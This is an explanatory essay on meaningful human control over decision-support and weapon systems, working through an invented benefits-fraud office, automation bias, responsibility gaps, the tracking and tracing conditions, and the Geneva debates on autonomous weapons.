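# Meaningful human control over decision-support systems: what it requires and how to build for it

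## Why a person who takes the final decision may still not be in control

People have meaningful human control over a system-aided decision when they have enough control to steer the outcome and to be held fairly responsible for it. The phrase comes from a debate about weapons, but the demand now also covers software that advises doctors, officials, drivers and commanders. A person nearly always makes the final decision in these cases, so it is easy to assume that they have meaningful control.

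An imaginary benefits office handles 10,000 claims a month, of which 200 are fraudulent. A software tool scores every claim and flags 650 as suspicious. Of these, 160 are fraudulent and 490 are honest, so about one flag in four is right. The tool does not stop payments itself. An officer looks at the flagged claims and signs every decision to stop a payment, but may still not control those decisions.

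On paper, the officer in this invented office has complete control, because no payment stops without the officer's signature and the officer may refuse to sign. But if the officer signs all 650 cases, 490 honest people lose their money that month, the same 490 who would have lost it if the tool had stopped payments automatically. Another officer might read the files and refuse to sign in most of those 490 cases. Both offices would have the same procedure and a signature on every stopped payment, so a claimant could not tell from the signature which kind of officer had handled the case.

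The invented numbers are not far-fetched. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an automated system to pick out housing benefit claims for review. Official figures in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) show that two-thirds of the claims it marked as potentially high risk over three years were legitimate. The department had justified the roll-out with a pilot in which two-thirds of high-risk cases did involve a wrong payment, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures. A caseworker who relied on the pilot would have thought each flag about twice as likely to be correct as it was. The parallel is loose, since those flags led to reviews and a wrong payment may be an honest error.

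A decision-support system is software that informs, ranks or recommends while a person formally takes the decision. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports a panel on military AI at which Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, distinguished systems by how their results lead to action. Some can pass a result directly to whatever carries it out, even if a human has been placed in between, while a decision-support system needs a person to act on the result.

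Gregor Pavlin, an engineer on the same panel, distinguished support that describes a situation from support that suggests what to do about it. People later in the process have far more chances to catch the software's mistakes when it identifies objects in a satellite image than when it chooses the action. The invented flag falls between the two. It describes a claim, but it comes close to suggesting an action because an officer has few options for a claim that looks fraudulent.

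### Where the phrase comes from

The demand for meaningful human control first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons. The British government had assured Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". *Killer Robots* compared that promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, whose drafters thought that letting a drone fire based on its own sensors was only a small technical step, and entirely legal if the system could properly assess the rules of war. The two positions are compatible if setting a mission's parameters counts as control. But somebody always sets them, so every weapon would then be under human control and the promise would rule out nothing.

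Article 36 therefore set further requirements. The people who plan an attack need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive act. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. These requirements apply to each individual attack.

Article 36 (2016) based the phrase "meaningful human control" on two premises. The first is that hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, does not supply the missing control. "Meaningful" therefore requires some greater degree of control than that person has. The group admitted that the word was a placeholder. "Appropriate" or "sufficient" would have been just as vague until someone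 specified how much control is required.

According to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the words "human control" were already in use, for instance in a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense, when Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". People soon dropped "over individual attacks", so one speaker could mean control over a weapon and another control over each use of it. The same confusion could arise in the invented office. A manager who can switch the tool off controls the tool, but that doesn't settle whether anyone controls the decision on a particular claim, which is what the claimant cares about.

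The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, though it is sometimes credited to two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, first name the philosophers as the source of the concept, then credit Article 36 in a later section. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, cite Article 36 for the principle themselves. They contributed a theory of it at a time when diplomats had discussed the phrase at the UN for several years, but policy-makers and engineers still had no detailed account of what it meant.

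### What presence in the loop leaves out

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give a clear example of a person who takes the final action without being in control. The person sits in a room with orders to press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires the weapon every time, but the control is "far from meaningful". Article 36 used an earlier version of this example in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) to argue against the idea that having a person "in", "on" or "touching" the loop is enough.

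Horowitz and Scharre use a second case to show that a person can depend on machines and still be in control. A fighter pilot fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot has seconds to decide, knows the target only through sensors and computers, and relies on another computer to steer the missile. They still count the pilot as in control, because the pilot combines the reading with other knowledge about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether this shot is lawful. Unlike the person in the room, the pilot knows enough to have a reason to hold fire on the same reading.

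Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also use the button example, and they give three reasons why a person's presence is not enough for control. One is lack of influence or information. A person may be able to change some parts of a process but not the parts that matter more morally, or may lack the facts and options needed to change anything. The invented officer can refuse to sign, but does not choose the score at which the tool flags a claim or the records behind the score. If only flagged claims reach the desk, the officer never sees 9,350 of the 10,000, including 40 fraudulent ones, and the claims that do arrive are already under suspicion. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly argues that an operator may remain responsible for the final decision while the system redistributes attention, confidence and responsibility in ways that shape the judgment.

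Influence may not be enough either. People can make a real difference through deliberate acts and still lack the psychological capacity to respond well in the circumstances, or not be in a position to understand what the system can do. The invented tool could cause the second problem. Its supplier could truthfully advertise that it catches 80% of fraudulent claims (160 of 200) and wrongly flags only 5% of honest ones (490 of 9,800). Yet most of its flags are wrong, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so the tool flags about three honest claims for every fraudulent one. An officer who has only the two percentages could easily assume that a flag is usually right, and start from that mistake even when studying every file with care.

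The remaining reason is legal. Strict liability, which makes someone pay for a harm whether or not they were at fault, requires little more than a causal link. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a government cannot create responsibility just by naming somebody. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that if the named person lacked those things, holding them responsible may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

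### Who answers for a wrong decision

When the person who takes the final decision lacks control, there may be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible because nobody had enough control. Andreas Matthias introduced this problem for learning machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Responsibility requires knowledge and control, but a machine that keeps learning from its surroundings is hard or impossible to predict and control. Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot bridge.

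A responsibility gap can open even if the invented tool does not learn. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out that bureaucracies and companies caused harms for which no one was clearly responsible long before learning machines existed. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. In the invented office, a supplier, the manager who set the threshold, another agency that sent a faulty record, and the officer may all have contributed to one wrongly stopped payment. Each may honestly say that they could not have foreseen the mistake.

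Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also distinguish blame from other kinds of responsibility that can be missing. The claimant may only want to know why the money stopped, without wanting anyone punished. If the officer can answer only that the system flagged the claim, the office has failed in public accountability, whoever is at fault. Staff may also lose the ability to explain their reasons to one another. And people who build or use a system may be unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the motivation to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a gap in active responsibility.

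Every decision in the invented office carries an officer's name, but the name shows only who will be blamed. If the officer lacked the information or understanding to decide otherwise, blaming them for the 490 stopped payments is unfair, and the responsibility gap remains, although some writers dismiss it as a false problem. The office can and should still compensate the claimants, but it can do so whether or not anybody was in control. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments invite this unfair blame: when a policy relies on human oversight that does not work, vendors and agencies can shift accountability for the harm to front-line staff.

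### Why careful people go along with the machine

Even if the invented officer knows the one-in-four figure, has the file open and has every right to refuse, automation bias can weaken the officer's control. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what it does not report. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors and omission errors. The officer makes a commission error by stopping an honest claim because the tool flagged it, although papers in the file contradict the flag. An omission error is letting a fraudulent claim through because no flag appeared, which could happen with any of the 40 fraudulent claims that the invented tool leaves unmarked.

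In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. These findings are discouraging for an office that hopes to solve the problem through hiring or training. Parasuraman and Manzey trace the bias partly to attention. Complacency, a related drop in watchfulness, sets in when other tasks compete with the automated one, as they do for anyone with a queue of files.

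The bias also appears with newer tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in fields including AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when the correction took extra effort. According to the report, the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. If people correct less when correcting is more work, then the number of steps an officer needs to refuse a recommendation matters, and the system's builder can change it.

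### Why a rule that a human must decide falls short

Most governments have tried to secure human control through rules. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, 14 require human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Rules against solely automated decisions are the easiest to satisfy. At least when read literally, they don't cover a decision with any nominal human involvement, so an agency can comply by adding a person who clicks to approve. The invented office already complies, even in the month when the officer signs all 650.

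Requiring human discretion goes further than requiring a person to take the final decision, but Green reads the evidence as showing that people use discretion badly. London police officers working with live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often err in the other direction and overrule an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, which increases detention. None of the seven policies that require meaningful human input defines the term.

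Green also reports a case that went better. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scored families for risk. The staff and the judges had much the same formal discretion to disagree, so something else must explain the different results.

A rule that a human must decide has some value. It forbids the invented office to connect the tool directly to the payments, and it gives the claimant a person to write to. But it settles only who signs. The people who build and buy the system decide what the officer sees, which choices the screen offers and whether refusing takes longer than agreeing, all before the first claim arrives. This is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want moral demands to be design requirements that engineers can build to. They propose two requirements. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and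 facts, and every outcome must be traceable to a person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it.

Green is less hopeful that design will suffice. If people mostly cannot oversee algorithms, a better interface may only make a faulty tool look legitimate and give the agency a false sense of security. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their planned oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use the tool. Still, both positions reject the assumption that a person's presence ensures control, and a design requirement is worth little unless an agency is willing to leave the tool switched off when it fails to meet that requirement.

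On the panel that Woodcock reports, Klonowska argued that the word "control" places the human above the machine as an independent judge, when in practice nobody can separate the machine's influence on a decision from the person's. The word also suggests that a person either has control or doesn't, although this depends on circumstances, such as whether a user has five hours to decide or one. That is a good reason to distrust any checklist that certifies control once and for all, but there is still a difference between the pilot and the person watching the light bulb. Before anyone builds the invented tool, whoever orders it has to say what must be true of the officer's position for a stopped payment to count as the officer's own decision.

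## Stating the requirement: two conditions a system can meet or fail

Whoever orders the invented benefits tool needs a requirement that somebody can check. "An officer takes the final decision" is easy to check, but an officer who signs all 650 flagged cases meets it. "The officer has meaningful control" is the right goal, but a supplier can't tell from it what to build. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replaced that goal with two conditions, one on what the decision responds to and one on who is responsible for it. They extended a theory of how people control their own actions to people who act through machines.

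### How people control their own actions

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be responsible for an action that has causes, such as brain chemistry or upbringing. Incompatibilists say that responsibility would require a power to escape those causes. Compatibilists say that people can be responsible for a caused action if they had the right kind of control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven work within compatibilism, without defending it against its rivals, because it doesn't base responsibility on a special power that only humans have. Handing part of a decision to a machine therefore doesn't automatically remove responsibility for it.

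The two conditions are based on guidance control, a concept from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). A person has guidance control over an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

A process responds to reasons if a strong reason to do otherwise would change the action in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic person may accept that they should go into the street to rescue someone and still be unable to leave the house. Fischer and Ravizza excuse them because the phobia prevents that reason from changing what they do. Their test is how the process that actually operated would behave in other circumstances, whether or not the person could have brought those circumstances about.

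A process is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. They must believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they knew it would land at random and chose to rely on it. Victims of brainwashing may still respond to reasons, but the process behind their decisions belongs to someone else.

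To extend the idea from one person to an office with software, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the software as part of the process through which people act. Some philosophers of mind already hold that human thinking extends into tools outside the head. In the invented office, the process would run from the arrival of a claim to the stopped payment and include the tool, the screen and the officer. This step is the most open to objection, because Fischer and Ravizza mainly had a single mind in view, and an office has no single mind that could recognise a reason. Still, the claimant suffers the result of the whole process, so it makes sense to ask whether the whole process responds to reasons.

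### From knowledge to tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took a sharper account of "responds to reasons" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick addressed an old puzzle about why some true, justified beliefs fall short of knowledge. Suppose Federer is about to beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final when a viewer goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC fills the gap with last year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serve for the match, and switches off. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief that Federer won is true and well supported, but the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

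Nozick therefore set four conditions for a person to know some proposition P:

1. P is true.
2. The person believes P.
3. If P were not the case, the person would not believe P.
4. If P were the case, the person would believe P.

The viewer fails condition 3. Conditions 3 and 4 are stronger than the ordinary "if–then" of logic because they concern what would happen in other circumstances. An ordinary "if–then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so "if this claim is honest, the tool does not flag it" would be true of every fraudulent claim, whatever the tool did. Nozick's version depends on what the tool would do with the same claim if it were honest.

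Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these two conditionals to a method of finding something out. Their example is a soldier who relies on a system to detect children near a target. If no children were there, the method would not report any, and if children were there, it would. In the invented office, P is "this claim is fraudulent". If the claim were honest, the office's method would not classify it as fraudulent, and if it were fraudulent, the method would.

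No real method will pass every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept probabilistic methods and let each user set a reliability threshold for the purpose at hand. About three in four of the invented tool's flags fall on honest people, so even if its success rates look good enough, the office cannot treat a flag as its method for concluding that a claim is fraudulent. At most, it can use flags to choose which files to read. The success rates also describe only the claims that happened to arrive, while the conditionals also cover claims that could have arrived. For example, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background did well on its photographs but would have failed on a husky in the snow.

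The tracking condition requires that a system's behaviour change with the relevant facts and with the relevant human reasons, meaning what people are trying to do and why. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system that does not respond to both is not under meaningful human control, however efficient it is and even if it achieves worthy goals.

### What a late form should change

Suppose a late form raises a claim's fraud score in the invented office. Two claimants each send the form three weeks late, and their records are otherwise identical. One was hiding a new job and the other was in hospital. If the tool has only each form's arrival date, it gives both claims the same score. The hospital stay makes no difference to the output, so the tool does not track it.

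If the tool does have the hospital dates, lateness should stop counting towards the claimant's score, and the flag should disappear unless something else in the record supports it. If the dates instead show that the claimant left hospital a month before the deadline, the stay does not explain the delay and the lateness should count. The office needs the tool to track whether the stay explains the delay, so lowering the score for any hospital record would not be enough.

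Many offices will have no access to hospital records, and may have good privacy reasons not to want it. The output can still show the officer that lateness raised the score and that the record doesn't explain the lateness, so the officer can ask the claimant before stopping the money. Both claimants get the same score, but the officer decides their cases differently because asking brings the hospital stay into the process. The condition covers the people and the software together, so either can do the tracking, but the officer can do it only with the time and means to ask.

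The reasons can also change while the facts stay the same. Suppose lawmakers give ill people a longer deadline. The claimant's situation is the same, but the office should now continue a payment that it would have stopped a week earlier. If the supplier needs a year to adjust the tool and officers must follow its output until then, the office tracks the facts but not the reasons. It fails in the same way if the hospital letter is in the file, everyone believes it, and the payment stops anyway because the score is above the threshold.

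A builder can sometimes meet the tracking condition by changing the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car that cannot safely deal with cyclists could still be under control if it drives in a separate lane. Similarly, the invented office could remove lateness from the score and have someone telephone claimants whose forms are late.

### Who answers for the stopped payment

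Suppose the office wrongly stops the hospital patient's money. The tracing condition requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. Philosophers already apply tracing to drunk drivers. A driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person's earlier and later actions to those of many people and a machine.

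Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition requires somebody who designs, operates or deploys the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Even if all of these people act in good faith, there is a responsibility gap.

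The invented office could easily have the same gap. The supplier's engineers know three flags in four are wrong, and assume the officers will catch the mistakes. The officers know they will be blamed, but they have read only the supplier's percentages and think a flag is usually right. A complete log of who clicked what would not close this gap.

Who can answer for the wrongful stop therefore depends on what each person knew and could do. The officer can answer for it if they knew how often flags are wrong, could see that lateness had raised the score, and had a way to ask about it. If the officer had no way to ask, the stop may trace back to a manager who knew the one-in-four figure, set the threshold and gave officers no time for questions, even if that manager never saw the file. If the supplier hid the figure from the manager, the stop traces back to people at the supplier, provided they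 understood what hiding it would lead to. If nobody fits any of these descriptions, the office has failed the condition, even if someone signed the decision.

People also have a duty to look ahead. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that before entering a cockpit, pilots should check whether it will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips the check and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible for being trapped. Designers have a duty to make such a check possible. An officer in the invented office should ask what a flag is based on before signing the first one, and the supplier should make sure there is an answer.

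The tracing condition therefore requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just someone to blame. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, suggests how a design can weaken that motivation. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. These feelings about responsibility may be mistaken, but the tracing condition depends partly on what people understand about their own role. An officer who has only one real option may stop thinking of the decisions as their own.

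### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, but it does not settle whose. A system may ignore its operator's wishes and still be under control if it responds to those of designers, policy-makers or legislators. An automated car, for instance, should obey the traffic rules even if its driver would rather it did not. In the invented office, the officer wants to clear the queue, the manager wants to lose less money to fraud, and the lawmakers wanted to support everyone who is entitled. A tool that makes signing quick helps the officer clear the queue but may defeat the lawmakers' aim.

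In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering such reasons on a scale from near ("proximal") to distant ("distal"). For example, a car steers right because its driver intends to steer right, but the driver also intends to leave the highway, get home, go to bed early and so do well at work the next day. Nearer reasons are often simpler and closer in time to the action. To avoid responsibility gaps, a system should respond to both near and distant reasons. The scale helps a buyer list the reasons but doesn't determine which should prevail when they conflict. For instance, the officer's near reason for stopping the hospital patient's payment is that the score is above the threshold, while the lawmakers' distant reason for continuing it is that the patient is entitled to the money.

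Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, which on an influential account is a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. Both kinds of reason occur all along the scale from near to distant, so a reason's position on the scale does not determine which kind it is.

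The difference matters to the hospital patient. Suppose the manager believes late forms indicate fraud. A tool that follows this belief tracks the manager's motivating reasons, but it keeps stopping payments to people whose forms were late because they were ill. Their illness is a normative reason to keep paying them, and the tool does not track it.

Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons, because its appeal comes from theories of individual responsibility. Under those theories, addicts and people under hypnosis lack control even though they act on motivating reasons, because they cannot act on good ones.

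This creates a difficulty for anyone who also uses tracking to find out who is responsible. The idea was that the people whose reasons the system tracks are the people in control of it. But many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that moral reasons are agent-neutral, which means that they apply to everyone alike. The hardship of an honest claimant would then be as much a reason for the supplier as for the officer, and nobody could say whose reason the tool had tracked. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

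- **Deny that reasons are agent-neutral.** This is costly, because many people hold theories that imply they are.
- **Track motivating reasons after all.** The condition then loses the support of the theories of responsibility that made it plausible.
- **Leave responsibility to tracing alone.** Tracking would ask only whether the system responds to the right facts and reasons.

Veluwenkamp prefers the last option, and a builder should too. It replaces one confused question with two clear ones, whether the decision responds to what matters and who answers for it. But it casts doubt on one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, in which a commander knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack. They say the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's wrong reasons. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the attack seems to fail that condition,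 though the tracing condition still makes the commander fully responsible.

The office still has to decide which facts are good reasons, and people may disagree about that. The obvious place for the invented office to start is the law on who is entitled to benefits, since neither the supplier nor the officer has the authority to replace it.

### Turning the conditions into engineering

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, looked for properties that engineers could build into a system to meet the two conditions. One of their examples resembles the invented office. An employer's software scores video interviews, the employer sets the pass mark, and neither the employer nor the candidates get an explanation of the scores. They arrived at four properties:

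- **An explicit domain of use.** Makers of automated cars already specify the roads and weather in which a car can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what the system ought and ought not to do, and call the result a moral operational design domain. For the invented tool, it might allow scoring claims for review and forbid scoring claims from people known to be in hospital.
- **Compatible representations.** The people and the software need matching models of the task and of each other's limits. In the hiring case, everyone must mean the same thing by "competence". In the invented office, officers must not read "suspicious" as "probably fraudulent" when only one flag in four is right.
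- **Ability and authority to match responsibility.** Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who merely signs off the hiring software's recommendations has the authority to reject them but not the ability.
- **Links between the system's actions and people's decisions.** Looking forward, anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. Looking back, it should be easy to find the decisions that led to any outcome, so the designers and managers must record theirs too.

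Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the links demand more than the original tracing condition, but the links make it possible to check whether a system meets that condition. The researchers consider each of the four properties necessary but do not claim that together they guarantee control. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) draws on work about weapons, automated driving and healthcare to derive nine principles and a general map of what influences a system. The map puts the technology and its user at the centre, with designers, trainers and the physical surroundings around them, and regulators and society further out. The paper's most useful addition is an account of how control improves over time. Users learn from experience and some software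 learns from data, while people further away can retrain the users or change the software. If claimants in the invented office keep winning their appeals, somebody who can change the score should be told.

Calvert concedes that the framework captures tracking less easily than tracing, because somebody must define and validate the reasons separately for each system. Calvert also suggests that healthcare has no such framework yet because a clear human controller is always in charge of a support system. That is a weak reason to wait, since the invented officer is a clear human controller in the same sense and may control very little.

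The person at the desk gets more attention from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing. They say that a person who oversees a system is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives them only a pseudo-option.
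- **Epistemic access.** They know enough about their situation, including which interventions exist and what each would do. They don't need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control.** They can choose any of the actions open to them and carry it out. Exhaustion can undermine this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** They want to do the job properly.

An overseer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. To be effective, the overseer also needs fitting intentions. A racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately marks down applicants of colour meets the conditions for responsibility but is still a bad overseer.

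These conditions close a gap in the tracing condition, which a manager who never sees a claim can satisfy. The invented office could have such a manager while a nightly payment run still reversed its officers' refusals. Intentions are the hardest of the four conditions to specify. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the conditions to the design of oversight work. It acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, though satisfying work could make good ones more likely.

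### Whether the phrase is too vague

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report complaints that meaningful human control is ill-defined, does not account for how systems operate in practice and gives designers no concrete guidance. Some of the vagueness was deliberate, since Article 36 offered "meaningful" as a placeholder. The placeholder was useful to diplomats who agreed only in broad terms, but a supplier cannot build a system to meet it.

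The phrase also leaves open who controls what. In the invented office, the supplier controls the data that shaped the tool, the manager controls the threshold, and the officer controls the individual decision. Lawmakers control whether offices may use such tools, and claimants have some control if they can see the accusation and reply. Someone who says "humans are in control" could mean any of these, and one kind of control can exist without the others.

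People also want control for different purposes, which can require different designs. If the office only wants fewer mistakes, it should put a person wherever that prevents the most mistakes, and leave people out if they wouldn't prevent any. If it wants somebody to answer for each decision, it needs a person with knowledge and power even where that person adds no accuracy. If it wants claimants to be able to challenge decisions, it has to give reasons to them as well as to the officer. Sterz and colleagues built their definition around reducing risk, and accept that a different aim could lead to a different definition. *Don't blame me* likewise concludes that knowledge and causal influence may matter less when oversight serves only to improve performance.

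These objections hold against the phrase "meaningful human control" on its own, but they are weaker against the two conditions. Tracking and tracing require a buyer to specify which facts and reasons matter and which people must understand the system. Two offices may specify these differently and both have a requirement that a supplier can build to. The conditions do not determine an office's purpose, so the office has to decide that first.

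### Control with nobody watching

Article 36 wanted human control over each individual attack. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that this demand is effectively a ban, because it would rule out even long-used defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles. People can exercise control in advance by limiting where and when a system operates and what it may act on. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night when farmers are at home. The weapon then carries out the commander's intentions with nobody watching. Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith, and excludes systems that keep learning during use.

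Wood also objects to the tracking condition itself. A thermostat keeps an office at the temperature its user chose. If a visitor has a medical condition that cold makes worse, the user has a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. The user still controls the thermostat, though, and a user who forgets about the visitor neglects a duty without losing control.

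Part of this objection disappears if tracking covers the user and the thermostat together, since the user could have responded to the visitor's illness. But Wood adds that control would remain even if the user could change the setting only early in the morning. Nothing in the room could then respond to the visitor for the rest of the day, so the two views still conflict. Tracing handles this case better because the outcome leads back to the morning's choice, as the crash leads back to the drink.

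The views are closer on weapons than the argument suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an outcome from far away and long beforehand. They consider a proposal that commanders keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures, but doubt whether, under current procedures, commanders understand the weapons well enough and realise that they are responsible for what the weapons do.

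Managers in the invented office can exercise some control in advance. For example, they can forbid the tool to flag a claim for lateness alone, and that rule works even when no one is on duty. But the commander's method depends on choosing a time and place where the weapon's weakness does not matter, and a benefits office cannot choose its claimants. Some claimant will always have a good explanation that no manager anticipated. For decisions that can leave a person without money, the office therefore needs both the rules and an officer who can hear the explanation.

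### A specification for the invented office

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good, so a system that meets both conditions may still do wrong. If the law on benefits were cruel, an office with excellent control would enforce it accurately, and it would be clear who was responsible. The specification below therefore covers only control, and the office must justify its rules separately.

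| Requirement | What must be true in the invented office | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The office writes down the reasons that govern a stopped payment, and puts legal entitlement above clearing the queue | The supplier's settings decide by default |
| Tracking the facts | A hospital stay that explains a late form lowers the score, or comes to light before the payment stops | The result is the same with or without the hospital stay |
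| Tracking the reasons | When the rule on late forms changes, decisions change on the day it takes effect | The tool applies the old rule and officers may not depart from it |
| Tracing | For every stopped payment, the office can name a person who knew that one flag in four is right and that they would answer for the result | The supplier has the knowledge and the officer has the responsibility |
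| Officer's power | A refusal to sign keeps the money flowing | A later automatic step reverses the refusal |
| Officer's knowledge | The officer sees what raised the score and what the record leaves unexplained, and can ask the claimant | The officer sees only a flag |
| Limits set in advance | A named manager decides which claims the tool may not score and when to switch it off | The tool scores everything because nobody excluded anything |

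## What the rules and debates on weapons ask for

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in September 2026 their experts agreed on a text that requires human control and describes how people should exercise it. The text leaves out most systems that only advise a person, so it will rarely apply to decision-support systems, though their builders can borrow its ideas.

### Filling in the placeholder

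Article 36 had left the word "meaningful" as a placeholder. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of war, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 tried to fill it in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for the Geneva talks. They named four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome they want, how the technology works and the setting in which they will use it.
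- A person acts in good time and can still intervene in good time.
- Somebody is accountable, to a certain standard, for what happens.

Roff and Moyes spread these elements over time. Designers and legal reviewers contribute before a war, commanders and operators during it, and courts and investigators afterwards. This makes the list more useful than a demand for a person at the trigger, but it doesn't specify how much of each element is enough. The invented tool would satisfy a loose reading of the first element because it gives the same claim the same score every time, even though three out of four of its flags would be wrong.

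Horowitz and Scharre, who gave the example of the person watching a light bulb, had offered a shorter list of requirements the year before. Under their list, people must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. Engineers must design and test the weapon, and instructors must train its users, so that control is effective.

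They were also unsure whether meaningful human control is a new legal principle or only a description of what the law of armed conflict already requires. States were still arguing about this in 2026. They also worried that a strict standard might condemn weapons that nobody had thought to question. People have fired at targets without perfect knowledge of them since the catapult, and if ordinary artillery fails the test, the test can't explain what is special about autonomous weapons.

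### Control before the trigger

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher on military targeting, thought the debate focused on the wrong moment. Her *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) describes how an air force attacks a planned target. A commander sets objectives. Analysts then propose and check targets, lawyers give advice, planners match a weapon to each target and estimate the harm to civilians, and a commander approves the attack. The pilot comes late in this process. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on given coordinates may never see the building, perhaps because of cloud, and depends on everyone who worked on the mission before take-off.

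If control is judged only by the person at the trigger, this pilot has little of it, although nobody would call the weapon autonomous. Ekelhof argues that control is distributed. The armed force exercises it throughout the targeting process, so a debate about the last few seconds leaves out most of it.

She is right about how armed forces work, and the same is true of the invented office, where the manager's threshold shapes more outcomes than any one officer does. But when many people share control, it can turn out that none of them exercises it. If the analyst assumes that the lawyer checked the target, and the lawyer assumes that the pilot will look, the process leaves a responsibility gap. The tracing condition guards against this.

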